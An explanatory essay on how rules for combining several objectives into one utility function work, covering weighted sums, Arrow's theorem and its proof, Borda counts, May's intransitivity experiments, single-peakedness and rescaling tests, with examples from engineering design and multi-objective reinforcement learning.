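# Social choice and utility aggregation: how rules for combining preferences shape the utility function in decisions with several objectives

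## What does it mean to combine several objectives into one utility function?

In a decision with several objectives, the options differ in more than one way that matters to the person choosing. A doctor choosing a treatment cares about how well it works and about its side effects. *A practical guide to multi-objective reinforcement learning and planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a reservoir with a hydroelectric plant. The operator wants to generate power, keep farmers supplied with water and avoid floods. Storing more water through the winter and spring helps the farmers in the irrigation season but makes a flood more likely, so no setting of the dam gates is best for all three objectives.

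An option is anything the decider could choose. An objective, sometimes called a criterion or attribute, is one respect in which the decider evaluates the options, such as cost or safety. Each objective gives at least a ranking of the options from best to worst, possibly with ties, and often a number for each option as well. A utility function is any assignment of numbers to options in which the preferred option always gets the higher number.

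Combining several objectives into one utility function means choosing an overall utility function that takes an option's scores on all the objectives and returns one number. The best option is the one with the highest number. An aggregation rule is the procedure for turning many evaluations into one, whether by adding, multiplying or voting.

### Utilities and lotteries

If a utility function only has to reproduce a ranking, the size of the gaps between its numbers means nothing. For someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, the numbers 3, 2, 1 represent the ranking as well as 100, 2, 1 do. The standard way to give the gaps a meaning is to ask about lotteries, which are lists of possible outcomes with a probability attached to each.

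In 1947 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if a person's preferences over lotteries meet four conditions, a utility function can represent them, and the sizes of the differences between its values are meaningful. Completeness requires that, of any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity requires that someone who prefers lottery A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Continuity requires that if one outcome is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, some gamble between the first and third is as good as getting the second for certain. Independence requires that a preference between two lotteries stays the same when the same third lottery is mixed into both in the same proportion.

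The proof constructs the function by assigning the worst outcome a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1. Any outcome in between is compared with a gamble between the best and the worst. Its utility is the probability of the best outcome at which the person is indifferent between taking the gamble and getting the in-between outcome for sure. If that probability is 70%, the utility is 0.7. The person then prefers whichever lottery has the higher expected utility, which is the average of these numbers weighted by probability. A function built this way is called a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility. The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary, as it is for the freezing and boiling points on a thermometer, and this creates a problem when adding two such utilities together.

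The theorem also applies to outcomes that involve several objectives. An outcome can be a whole state of the reservoir, including its floods, harvests and kilowatt-hours, and a person who meets the four conditions has one utility function over such outcomes. The theorem does not specify how that function depends on the separate scores.

Completeness is the hardest condition to satisfy when a decision involves several objectives. Someone who knows that one flat is cheaper and another quieter may have no view about which is better overall. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, many philosophers deny that rationality demands such a view, because they think rationality constrains only the judgements a person actually holds. Most decision theorists follow Richard Jeffrey in requiring only that the missing preferences could be filled in without violating the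 other conditions.

### Three options and three rules

Suppose three options have the following scores on two objectives, where higher is better and the scales make it sensible to add, multiply and compare the scores.

| Option | First objective | Second objective | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | **11** | 10 | 1 |
| B | 6 | 4 | 10 | **24** | 4 |
| C | 4.5 | 4.5 | 9 | 20.25 | **4.5** |

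Adding the scores picks A, multiplying them picks B, and judging each option by its worse score picks C. All three rules are simple enough that a designer might write one down without much thought.

The decider could try to avoid choosing a rule by discarding every option that is plainly worse than another. An option Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. A fourth option scoring (5, 3) would be discarded, since B is better on both objectives. But A, B and C all survive, because A is better than B on the first objective and worse on the second, as B is compared with C, and A compared with C. The options that no other available option dominates make up the Pareto front, which here contains all three. Hayes and colleagues observe that in practice the front is typically too large to be a useful answer. It also tends to be tedious to read.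 They mention, for example, an analysis of buying a single tank that listed some seventeen objectives.

Rankings alone don't separate the options either. The first objective orders them A, B, C and the second orders them C, B, A, so every head-to-head vote ends in a one-to-one tie. Awarding two points for first place, one for second and none for third gives each option a total of two. The sum, the product and the minimum can separate A, B and C only because they use the sizes of the scores.

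The plain sum is also only one of many possible weighted sums. If the first objective has weight *w* and the second has weight 1 − *w*, options A, B and C score 1 + 9*w*, 4 + 2*w* and 4.5. Option A wins when *w* is above 3/7, B wins between 1/4 and 3/7, and C wins below 1/4. The plain sum corresponds to *w* = 1/2. Deciding to add up the scores therefore leaves the choice almost as open as before until someone explains where the weights come from.

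In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns from numerical rewards for its actions. The options it compares are policies, and each policy is a plan that specifies which action to take in each situation. With several objectives, each reward is a list with one number per objective. Rodriguez-Soto (2026), in *Optimising Utility Functions in Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, gives the usual definition of the return as the sum of all rewards, where a reward that arrives *k* steps later is multiplied by γ raised to the power *k*. The discount factor γ is at least 0 and below 1. Calculating the return for each objective gives a return vector. If γ is 0.9, a policy that earns (5, 0) now and (0, 5) one step later has the return vector (5, 4.5). Choosing between policies with such vectors raises the same problem as choosing between A, B and C.

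### Objectives in the place of voters

Economists and political theorists have long studied a problem with the same structure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* describes that field as the study of procedures for turning individual inputs, such as votes or preferences, into collective decisions. The field began with Jean-Charles de Borda and Nicolas de Condorcet in eighteenth-century France and took its modern form in the 1950s.

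In *Social Choice Theory and Multicriteria decision aiding*, Bouyssou, Marchant and Perny (2008) point out that one can pass between social choice and multicriteria decision aiding by exchanging "candidate" for "action", "voter" for "criterion", and "collective preference" for "overall preference". In the example above, A, B and C become candidates in an election with two voters who disagree about everything. Kenneth May used the parallel in 1954 to study how one person's preferences arise from several criteria, and Kenneth Arrow applied it to industrial decisions in a 1986 book with Hervé Raynaud.

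Recent papers still draw the parallel between voting and decisions with several objectives. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) treats the comparison of machine-learning models on several metrics as an election in which the models are candidates and the metrics are voters, and adds that datasets or tasks could equally well be the voters. *Picking a Representative Set of Solutions in Multiobjective Optimization* (2025) borrows from the theory of electing committees to cut a large Pareto front down to a few options. The parallel is slightly less exact here, because an elected committee is meant to satisfy the voters, whereas this method's selection is meant to represent the candidates, and the objectives are used only to determine which candidates resemble each other.

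The parallel between objectives and voters gives a designer theorems to draw on, including Arrow's result that no rule for combining rankings meets a short list of modest-looking conditions. Those conditions were meant for people, so whether they apply to objectives depends on how closely objectives resemble voters, and the two differ in several respects.

Voters can sometimes get a result they prefer by misreporting their preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives an example with Borda's method, in which each voter awards four points to a first choice, three to a second, two to a third and one to a last. One voter ranks four candidates A, B, C, D and two others rank them B, A, C, D, so B beats A by 11 points to 10. If the first voter moves B to the bottom, B drops to 9 and A wins, which is what that voter wanted. A large part of social choice theory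 deals with this problem. A designer combining objectives such as price and failure rate can ignore much of that work, because these objectives have no stake in the result. The exception is an objective whose scores come from a person, since a safety department that wants a particular option to win could misreport the safety scores.

Voters also have a claim to equal treatment. Social choice theorists call the corresponding condition anonymity, which means that exchanging two people's ballots doesn't change the result. All three rules in the table satisfy it, so an option scoring (1, 10) would get the same sum, product and minimum as A. Anonymity is desirable in an election, but it is a defect if one objective is safety and the other is paint colour. Bouyssou and colleagues say that anonymity is irrelevant when the decider wants some criteria to count for more than others.

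A single decider with several objectives usually has some overall preferences before applying any rule, whereas an electorate has none before the votes are in. Bouyssou and colleagues describe someone who is sure that *x* is better than *z* and that *y* is better than *z*, and who needs help only with comparing *x* and *y*. The sure judgements are evidence about the rule. If a decider trusts weighted sums and is certain that B is better than A, the weight on the first objective must be below 3/7. If B is also clearly better than C, the weight must be above 1/4. Bouyssou and colleagues say that this extra information breaks the symmetry between social choice and decisions with several objectives, and that few theorems use it.

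The candidates in an election are given in advance, but someone has to draw up the options in a planning problem, and the list keeps changing as the work goes on. Conditions on how a rule should behave when options are added or removed therefore matter more when combining objectives than when combining votes.

Hayes and colleagues criticise the analogy more harshly. "Objectives are not agents", they write, and they think some researchers have been wrong to let objectives vote or bargain with each other over a policy. Voting rules find compromises between people who each have a separate utility. One person's objectives can differ in importance and can interact, as when extra power output is worth less once the turbines are wearing out, and that person may not like a compromise among them. This is a good argument against using an existing voting rule unchanged, but a weaker one against the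 method of social choice theory, which is to state conditions and work out which rules satisfy them. A designer can drop the anonymity condition and still use this method. Bouyssou and colleagues point to a theorem of this kind, by Kevin Roberts, that characterises the weighted sum.

### Is it all one objective in the end?

Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert argue in *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important* that AI safety research should make more use of reinforcement learning with several objectives. In the first substantive comment under their post, a reader asks whether this is just ordinary reinforcement learning with a more complicated objective. A program that calculates a vector of values *V* and then applies a combining function *S* is maximising the single quantity *S*(*V*).

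This is mathematically correct, and Hayes and colleagues agree that a known utility function turns the problem into one with a single objective. Someone who picks B because its product, 24, is the largest is maximising one number. One of the post's authors replied that in their own work the program learns a separate value for each objective and combines them only when it selects an action, but conceded that the choice of name is a matter of semantics.

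The commenter's two better replies concern what a designer loses by combining objectives too early. The first is that the combining function may change. Suppose an analyst reports only the sums for A, B and C, which are 11, 10 and 9. The next day, the decider concludes that the first objective deserves a weight of 0.3. With the original scores, the decider could quickly calculate that B now wins, with 4.6 to C's 4.5 and A's 3.7. Nobody can work this out from the sums alone. The commenter thinks brains rely on such adjustments. For example, a plan that involves eating gains value when a person is hungry and loses value when they are nauseous.

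Hayes and colleagues describe classes of problems like this. Wind-farm operators want both power and long-lasting turbines, but engineers do not understand how control settings cause wear well enough for anyone to fix the trade-off in advance. Governments plan military purchases over decades, and the next government will have other priorities. In such cases, the analysis should produce a set of good policies so that someone can choose among them once the weights are known.

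The commenter's second reply is that a person can inspect the separate scores. Hayes and colleagues imagine a household robot that has smashed a vase. If its owner asks why it didn't swerve, a robot with one all-purpose score can report only that swerving would have lowered the score by 3.451. A robot with separate scores can report that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of bumping into the dog by half a percentage point. The owner can then see whether the robot overestimated the risk to the dog or estimated it correctly but gave it too much weight. These mistakes need different repairs.

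Some evidence also suggests that combining objectives into one number by trial and error leaves better options undiscovered. Hayes and colleagues compare two studies of a controller for a wet clutch, which should engage quickly and with little loss of torque. The first team built both aims into a single reward and got acceptable results. A later team tried several utility functions with various settings, and some of the resulting policies were better than the first team's. This is only one case, but the mechanism is plausible, because engineers who stop at the first acceptable behaviour cannot know whether they missed a better one.

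The final choice may still need a combining function. Smith and colleagues list calibrating the objectives against each other as an unsolved problem, and concede that some relative scale must be set. Keeping the scores separate postpones the choice of rule and makes that choice easier to revise.

A more radical reply is that a single number cannot represent some preferences. In reinforcement learning, this dispute is about the reward hypothesis, the claim that all goals amount to maximising the expected total of one numerical reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) proves that such a reward exists whenever the preferences behind a goal satisfy certain rationality conditions. The paper also reports a proof by Miura that lists of rewards can express strictly more than single rewards. The two results are compatible because any goal that needs a list violates at least one of those conditions.

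Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, give the standard example of a preference that no single number can represent, lexicographic order. A lexicographic decider compares options on safety and looks at cost only to break exact ties. Suppose both scores can take any value from 0 to 1. At each level of safety, the best cost score must have a higher utility than the worst, which leaves a gap between the two utilities. Gaps for different safety levels cannot overlap, because any increase in safety outweighs any difference in cost. Each gap would therefore contain a different fraction, which is impossible because there are more safety levels between 0 and 1 than there are fractions.

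The example is sound, but the difficulty disappears when the list of options is finite. A decider who gives priority to the second objective ranks the options C, B, A, and the numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent that ranking.

Missing preferences are harder to dismiss. As *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes, anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis has to reject incomparability, the possibility that neither of two options is better and they are not equally good either. Any function *S*(*V*) gives A and C either different numbers, which ranks one above the other, or the same number, which makes them tie. But having no view about how A and C compare is different from finding them equally good. If A's second score rises from 1 to 1.1, someone who found them equally good will now prefer A, while someone who was undecided may well remain so.

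## Do the impossibility theorems about voting apply to objectives?

The best-known impossibility theorems concern rules that use only rankings. Decision makers often have only rankings to work with. Early in a project, for example, an engineer may be sure that one design will be lighter than another without knowing by how much. The simplest rule for such cases is a majority vote among the objectives, which ranks one option above another if it does better on more objectives.

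Gaertner (2018), in *Kenneth Arrow’s impossibility theorem*, gives an example where this goes wrong. An engineer must choose among four designs and wants low weight, a high power-to-weight ratio, and low cost.

| Design | Power (bhp) | Weight (kg) | Power/weight (bhp per tonne) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | 300 | 1,000 | 300 | 6,300 |
| D2 | 330 | 1,050 | 314 | 6,600 |
| D3 | 350 | 1,100 | 318 | 7,000 |
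| D4 | 400 | 1,300 | 308 | 6,200 |

From best to worst, the designs rank D1, D2, D3, D4 on weight; D3, D2, D4, D1 on power-to-weight ratio; and D4, D1, D2, D3 on cost. D1 therefore beats D2 on weight and cost, D2 beats D4 on weight and power-to-weight ratio, and D4 beats D1 on power-to-weight ratio and cost, so the majority preference is circular. Choosing D3 doesn't avoid the problem, because D1 and D2 both beat it.

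In 1785, Condorcet described cycles like this among voters. In such a cycle, the order of the comparisons decides the result. An engineer who compares D1 with D2, and then the winner with D4, ends up with D4. Comparing D2 with D4 first leads to D1, and comparing D1 with D4 first leads to D2.

### Cycles in one person's choices

In *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, May (1954) argued that one person's preferences can form a cycle for the same reason. No utility function can represent such preferences, because each option in the cycle would need a higher utility than itself.

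*Early Experiments in Consumer Demand Theory* (Moscati, 2004) describes how May asked 62 college students to choose between three hypothetical marriage partners, *x*, *y* and *z*. In intelligence the order from best to worst was *x*, *y*, *z*. In looks it was *y*, *z*, *x*, and in wealth it was *z*, *x*, *y*. The students saw only two candidates at a time, made the comparisons on different occasions, and could not declare a tie. Seventeen of them, about 27%, chose *x* over *y*, *y* over *z*, and *z* over *x*. May's explanation was that they picked whichever candidate was better on two of the three criteria.

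Other researchers doubted that cycles reveal much about preferences. Some attributed the cycles to May's ban on ties. The sociologist Arnold Rose had 74 students compare the seriousness of 13 crimes in pairs and repeat the task two months later. All but three students produced cycles, but more than 90% of the cycles from the first round did not recur in the second. The cycles that did recur involved crimes that the students had judged to be almost equally serious. Rose concluded that the cycles came from carelessness and from having to choose between crimes the students considered equally serious.

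This explanation does not fit May's result very well. All 17 cycles among the 62 students ran in the direction expected if students chose whichever option was better on a majority of the criteria. If the students had tossed a coin for each of the three pairs, about a quarter of them would also have produced cycles, but those cycles would have run in each direction about equally often.

The economist Andreas Papandreou reported more reassuring results at the same conference as May. Eighteen students chose between bundles of tickets, such as three basketball games and one symphony concert. At least 704 of the 810 sets of choices were compatible with a probabilistic version of transitivity. However, each set mixed only two kinds of outing. If those were the only two criteria, a majority cycle was impossible, because a majority would require both criteria to agree.

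May's experiment was small and informal, and it asked about imaginary spouses. *Transitivity of preferences* (2011) re-examines data from more than 20 studies of people and animals, and argues that there is still no unambiguous evidence of cyclic preferences in individuals. So it is uncertain how often people choose by a majority of criteria.

Nurmi, in *Making sense of intransitivity, incompleteness and discontinuity of preferences*, thinks that a person's preferences could reasonably form a cycle. Someone who compares three universities on research, teaching and outside impact may find that the first beats the second on two of these criteria, the second beats the third on two, and the third beats the first on two. This cycle is easy to understand, but it doesn't help someone choose a university.

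Nurmi also shows that majority voting can give contradictory answers when there are only two options. Suppose a voter compares candidates X and Y on five qualities, such as experience and negotiating skill, in each of three policy areas. On three of the qualities, X is better in two of the three areas, and on the other two, Y is better in all three. Counting quality by quality, X wins three to two. But if the area where X falls short is different for each of those first three qualities, Y is better on three of the five qualities in every area, so Y wins when counting area by area. Someone who groups detailed objectives under broader headings can therefore change the winner by grouping them differently.

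### The Borda count

The Borda count, which awards points for each position in a ranking, avoids cycles. In Gaertner's example, if first place is worth 3 points and last place none, D1 and D2 get 5 points each, and D3 and D4 get 4 each.

Many engineers compare designs using pairwise comparison charts. Dym, Wood and Scott (2002) show in *Rank Ordering Engineering Designs* that these charts give results identical to the Borda count. The Borda count also appears when programs learn a utility function from people's comparisons.

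Its weakness is that the comparison of two options can depend on a third. Suppose D3 loses some power, so its power-to-weight ratio falls from 318 to 312. D2 then comes first on that objective and beats D1 by 6 points to 5. Suppose instead that D3 keeps its power but its cost falls to 6,400, between the costs of D1 and D2. D2 then drops to last place on cost, and D1 beats it by 5 points to 4. The order of D1 and D2 differs between the two cases, although neither design has changed.

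This also gives whoever draws up the list of options some influence over the result. Someone who favours D1 could add a near-copy, D5, which weighs 1,010 kg, has a power-to-weight ratio of 295 and costs 6,290. With five options, a first place is worth 4 points, and D1 now beats D2 by 7 to 6. Discarding dominated options would not remove D5, because it is slightly cheaper than D1.

### Arrow's theorem

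In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any rule for combining rankings could avoid such problems. The conditions that Arrow imposed were about people's preferences. With objectives in place of people, the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy becomes:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule gives an answer for every possible combination of rankings by the objectives.
- Ordering: the answer is always a ranking of the options, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
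- Weak Pareto: if every objective ranks one option above another, the overall ranking does so too.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the overall comparison of two options depends only on how each objective ranks those two.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no single objective that the overall ranking follows whenever that objective ranks one option strictly above another.

Arrow proved that when there are at least three options, no rule meets all five conditions. Majority voting violates ordering, and the Borda count violates independence. A rule that ranks options by safety and uses cost only to break ties meets every condition except non-dictatorship.

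None of the theorem's conditions requires anonymity, the equal treatment of objectives. The theorem therefore still covers a rule that gives safety three votes and cost one, because that rule takes rankings as its input. The philosopher Maarten Franssen regards equally important criteria as the exception. Gaertner makes a similar point in reply, that an engineer can simply count an important criterion more than once.

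A different theorem does require the rule to treat all voters alike. Nicholas Baigent proved in 1987 that if such a rule also respects unanimity, small changes in the rankings sometimes alter the result more than large changes do. Nurmi applies this theorem to a person who makes mistakes in applying several criteria. It does not apply if the person gives the criteria different weights, because it assumes equal treatment.

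### Why the conditions conflict

The proof of Arrow's theorem starts with a rule that satisfies the first four conditions and shows that one objective must be a dictator. A group of objectives is decisive if the overall ranking places one option above another whenever every objective in the group does, however the other objectives rank them. A dictator is a decisive group with one member.

The proof first shows that a group of objectives is decisive for every pair of options if it determines the overall ranking of one pair when all other objectives disagree with it. Suppose the overall ranking puts *x* above *y* whenever every objective in the group does so and every other objective does the opposite. Take a third option *z*. Let the group rank the options *x*, *y*, *z*, and let all the other objectives rank *y* above both *x* and *z*. The overall ranking puts *x* above *y* by assumption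 and *y* above *z* by weak Pareto, so by transitivity it puts *x* above *z*. The other objectives could have ranked *x* and *z* either way, and by independence the overall ranking of these two depends only on how each objective ranks them. The overall ranking therefore puts *x* above *z* whenever every objective in the group does, however the other objectives rank them. Similar arguments extend the result to every other pair.

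The next step shrinks the group. By weak Pareto, all the objectives together are decisive. Split any decisive group with at least two members into two parts, and consider these rankings:

| Objectives | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| One part of the group | *x* | *y* | *z* |
| The other part | *y* | *z* | *x* |
| All remaining objectives | *z* | *x* | *y* |

Both parts of the group rank *y* above *z*, so the overall ranking does too. If the overall ranking also puts *y* above *x*, it agrees with the part that ranks *y* first even though every other objective ranks *x* above *y*, so that part is decisive by itself. Otherwise *x* is at least as good as *y* overall, and therefore above *z*. The overall ranking then agrees with the part that ranks *x* first even though every other objective ranks *z* above *x*, so that part is decisive by itself. Either way, a smaller group is decisive,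 and repeating the step a finite number of times leaves one objective, the dictator.

The table contains the same pattern as D1, D2 and D4 in Gaertner's example. The proof uses unrestricted domain to ensure that the rule must handle such patterns.

### Which condition can a designer give up?

Relaxing the ordering condition helps very little. One way to relax it is to allow ties that are not transitive, so that *x* ties with *y* and *y* with *z*, yet *x* is better than *z*. Allan Gibbard showed that if Arrow's other conditions hold, some group of voters then forms an oligarchy, meaning that society strictly prefers an option when all the group's members do, and any one member can block a strict preference. If every objective belongs to the oligarchy, one option counts as better than another only if every objective agrees, which returns the decider to something like the Pareto front.

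Dictatorship is more acceptable among objectives than among people, because objectives have no right to be heard. The philosopher Marcel Weber argues that fruitfulness should be a dictator when scientists choose between theories. Michael Scott and Erik Antonsson reject the idea for their own field, engineering design, and consider it irrational to let one criterion decide everything. Their objection has merit when the leading objective is measured finely. If two designs almost never have the same safety score, cost will almost never affect the choice under a rule that puts safety first, even when a tiny loss of safety would save a lot of money.

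Even an objective that seems to deserve absolute priority may not benefit from having it. In *Mr. Fit, Mr. Simplicity and Mr. Scope*, Morreau (2013) gives the example of a scientist who chooses theories only by how well they fit the data. Data contain errors, and a theory with many adjustable parameters can fit the errors too, in which case it will predict new data worse than a simpler theory would. A scientist who cares above all about accuracy therefore has to give simplicity some weight.

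Giving up independence leads to rules such as the Borda count. One argument for keeping the condition in elections is that rules without it are vulnerable to strategic voting. This is rarely a concern with objectives, but the D5 example shows that someone can manipulate the list of options instead, a risk designers should take more seriously. Dym and colleagues think losing independence is devastating in theory, but its practical consequences are less clear.

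### Can an objective change its mind?

The remaining condition, unrestricted domain, has caused the most argument. According to *Impossible by design?* (McComb, Goucher-Lambert and Cagan, 2017), Hazelrigg and Franssen hold that Arrow's theorem applies to every design problem with several criteria or several deciders. Scott and Antonsson deny that it applies to criteria. They argue that nearly all engineering requirements take one of three forms: less is better, more is better, or closer to a target is better. In each case, preferences are single-peaked, meaning that one point on a scale is best and options get worse the further they are from it in either direction.

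Duncan Black proved in 1948 that majority voting always produces a ranking without cycles if an odd number of voters have single-peaked preferences along the same scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with three bears who share a pot of porridge. Papa wants it as hot as possible, Mama wants it as cold as possible, and Baby likes warm best and cold least. A majority therefore prefers warm porridge to either hot or cold.

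Black's result needs one scale for all the objectives, and Scott and Antonsson's argument does not provide one. Weight is single-peaked on a scale of weight and cost on a scale of cost, but both would have to be single-peaked on the same scale. Gaertner uses the four designs to show that this can be impossible. However one arranges D1, D2 and D4 along a line, one of them lies between the other two, and the middle one cannot rank last on an objective that is single-peaked on that line. But D4 ranks last of the three on weight, D1 on the power-to-weight ratio and D2 on cost, so no arrangement makes all three objectives single-peaked. Scott and Antonsson add that real designs must also satisfy constraints, such as a maximum stress or a government regulation. Gaertner replies that there is no reason why the designs that pass should have single-peaked rankings.

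The example relies on the heaviest and most powerful design also being the cheapest, which is unusual. If D4 cost 7,500, cost would rank the designs in the same order as weight, and D1 would win every vote. Engineers whose objectives are closely related may rarely meet a cycle, but they cannot assume cycles will be rare just because each objective has a sensible scale.

The philosopher Susan Hurley raised a more general objection in the 1980s, while discussing conflicts between moral values. Unlike a voter, who may come to rank the same candidates differently, a moral criterion can rank given alternatives in only one way. Hurley therefore thought it inappropriate to require a procedure for weighing moral reasons to handle every combination of rankings.

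Many objectives outside ethics also could not have ranked the same options differently. A design that weighs 1,000 kg is lighter than one that weighs 1,300 kg, and adding 400 kg to the lighter one would make it a different design. The proof of Arrow's theorem depends on what a rule would do if the objectives ranked *x*, *y* and *z* in a cyclic pattern. If the objectives rank them in some other way, and could not have done otherwise, a decider has no obvious reason to care what the rule would do in the cyclic case.

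Philosophers of science have had a similar debate about choosing between theories. Thomas Kuhn argued that scientists share the criteria of accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness, but can reasonably weigh them differently. On this view there are too many acceptable procedures. Okasha (2011), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, warned that there might be none. If each criterion only ranks the theories, no procedure can satisfy all of Arrow's conditions, so none is acceptable if those conditions are all reasonable. Okasha saw no problem with one of them, unrestricted domain, because a procedure should handle whatever rankings the criteria produce.

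Morreau answers with a miniature model of science. A theory is a set of possible worlds, and the closer its nearest world is to one the data allow, the better it fits the data. It is as simple as its simplest world. Seven theories can be ranked in 47,293 ways, counting ties, so there are more than 2.2 billion ways to combine a ranking by fit with a ranking by simplicity. At most 511 of these combinations can occur in Morreau's example, one for each possible set of data. The ranking by simplicity never changes. The ranking by fit can change with the data, but adding worlds to a theory never makes it fit worse.

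Morreau's reply to Okasha, *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, applies Okasha's argument to real science, including the choice between Copernican and Ptolemaic astronomy. Morreau concludes that Kuhn's criteria can rank such rivals in only a few ways, so the argument does not threaten the rationality of science.

Okasha's own solution was to use more information than rankings. Bayesians, for example, multiply the prior probability of a theory by the probability of the evidence if the theory is true. Jacob Stegenga objected that in most cases of scientific interest only rankings are available, with no way of comparing them across criteria. But even if Stegenga is right, Arrow's theorem does not apply where Morreau is right about the domain, because the theorem requires all of its conditions to hold.

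Hurley's argument is most convincing for a single decision with known options. A company, however, might use the same rule every year to choose between three bids. The ranking of this year's bids by cost is fixed, but next year's bids may be ranked differently. If *x*, *y* and *z* stand for "first bid", "second bid" and "third bid", almost any combination of rankings may eventually occur. Morreau proves a variant of Arrow's theorem for labels used this way. It requires the criteria to rank different options in enough ways, rather than the same options in many ways. Some examples in the miniature model meet this requirement, and Morreau leaves open whether real science does.

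The company can still object to independence. When the alternatives are labels rather than particular bids, independence requires that if each objective's ranking of the first two bids is the same in both years, the rule's ranking of them must be too, even if the difference in cost was trivial one year and enormous the next.

### Theorems that need only one set of rankings

In 1976 Parks, and independently Kemp and Ng, proved versions of Arrow's theorem for a single, fixed set of rankings. These versions replace independence with neutrality, which requires the overall ranking to treat *x* and *y* in the same way as *z* and *w* if the objectives rank the two pairs in the same pattern. For example, if price favours *x* over *y* and *z* over *w*, while quality favours *y* over *x* and *w* over *z*, then *x* is better than *y* overall only if *z* is better than *w*.

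The case of two objectives shows how neutrality leads to a dictator. Options A and B from the first example scored (10, 1) and (6, 4), and the dominated option, now called E, scored (5, 3). The two objectives rank A and B in opposite orders. Under neutrality, either the first objective decides every such conflict, the second does, or every conflict is a tie. If every conflict were a tie, A would tie with both B and E, so B would have to tie with E. But B is better than E on both objectives and must be ranked above it. One objective must therefore decide every conflict, which makes it the dictator.

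This argument keeps each objective's ranking of the options fixed, so Hurley's objection does not apply to it. With more objectives, the proof is longer and needs a sufficiently varied set of options. It uses different trios of options where Arrow's proof uses different combinations of rankings.

A neutral rule must ignore everything about a pair of options except which objectives favour which option. If a tenant would pay £10 a month more for a much quieter flat, then under neutrality the same tenant must also be willing to pay £1,000 a month more for a flat that is barely quieter, since price favours one flat and quiet the other in both cases. The product rule also violates neutrality. It ranks B above A, so the second objective prevails, but it ranks B above C, so the first does.

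Neutrality is no more attractive when applied to people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of taking a little money from Peter, who is very rich, and giving it to Paul, who is very poor. Paul favours the transfer and Peter opposes it. Their preferences would be the same if their fortunes were reversed, so neutrality would require someone who approved of the first transfer to approve of taking from the poor to give to the rich. The economist Paul Samuelson ridiculed neutrality with a similar example about chocolate.

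A decision-maker who knows the sizes of the differences and can compare them across objectives has good reason to reject neutrality. Neutrality is harder to reject when only rankings are available, because they provide little information beyond the positions that the Borda count uses.

### How often do the rules fail?

Arrow's theorem shows that every rule violates some condition in some case, but not how common those cases are. McComb and colleagues estimated how often they occur in teams of designers. They asked 51 students to rate ceramic mugs with different heights, base widths and handles, and excluded 15 who rated two identical mugs inconsistently. From the remaining ratings, they estimated how preferences vary between people and used that estimate to simulate teams of 3 to 15 members choosing among 3 to 6 mugs. They also simulated teams whose members ranked the mugs at random.

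The researchers tested the Borda count and four other rules. Plurality counts first places, and veto counts how often an option avoids last place. Instant runoff repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first places. The Copeland rule gives an option one point for each majority win against another option and subtracts one for each loss. A result passed if it respected unanimous preferences and kept the original mugs in the same order when the researchers removed some or added others.

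| Rule | Passed with random rankings | Passed with rankings based on real ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | under 2% | under 5% |
| Veto | under 2% | under 5% |
| Instant runoff | under 2% | under 5% |
| Borda | over 10% | about 40% |
| Copeland | over 10% | over 65% |

Violations of independence were the limiting factor for every rule. The Copeland rule did best when there were few mugs and many team members, with a pass rate above 80%.

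These figures are about people, and McComb and colleagues do not think Arrow's theorem still applies once a team has agreed on how to measure its criteria. For combining objectives by rank, the column for random rankings is probably the better guide. The students' overlapping tastes made the group rankings more stable. Objectives are likely to agree less, especially after a decider discards dominated options, because this removes many of the comparisons on which they all agree. A typical design problem also has few objectives and many options, which is the less favourable combination.

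Many of the failures would be harmless, however. If adding a fifth mug changes the order of the third and fourth, a team that only wants the best one loses nothing. McComb and colleagues report that in Dym and colleagues' work, the Borda count's violations of independence rarely affected the most preferred options. Such violations are a greater concern for a team that uses the ranking to eliminate its worst design.

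## What must be comparable for each rule to make sense?

Arrow's theorem applies to rules that use only rankings. The sum, the product and the minimum also use the sizes of the scores, and those sizes may or may not be meaningful. In 1970 the economist Amartya Sen extended Arrow's framework to cover such rules. Each person supplies a utility function instead of a ranking, and the rule turns the resulting table of numbers into one overall ranking. The numbers need not be people's utilities. D'Aspremont and Gevers (2002) point out in *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability* that one can read the framework as an application of multi-objective decision theory.

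A design that weighs 1,000 kg also weighs about 2,205 lb, and the choice of unit should not affect which design is chosen. Sen turned this idea into a test. The designer decides which rescalings of the scores would leave their information unchanged, and the rule must give the same overall ranking before and after any of them. When the scores carry more information, fewer rescalings leave it unchanged, so the test is easier to pass. If only the order of the scores within each objective is meaningful, the ranking must stay the same under every change that preserves those orders, and the framework reduces to Arrow's. If the gaps within each objective are also meaningful, the ranking must stay the same only under changes of unit and zero, like the change from Celsius to Fahrenheit.

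Hurley points out that a criterion can rank given options in only one way. This doesn't undermine the test itself, because an engineer can still record the same weights in pounds. But the theorems below also assume that the rule can handle every combination of scores, so Hurley's point counts somewhat against them when the options are fixed.

### Rescaling A, B and C

The three options from the first example scored (10, 1), (6, 4) and (4.5, 4.5). The table gives each rule's choice after various changes to those scores.

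| Change to the scores | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A | B | C |
| Double the second objective's scores | B | B | B |
| Add 10 to the second objective's scores | A | A | A |
| Add 20 to every score | A | A | C |
| Take the square root of every score | B | B | C |

Doubling the second objective's scores makes the sums 12, 14 and 13.5, so B overtakes A. This has the same effect as giving the first objective a weight of 1/3. B also overtakes C on the minimum, because B's worse score is now 6 while C's is still 4.5. B still has the highest product because every product doubles.

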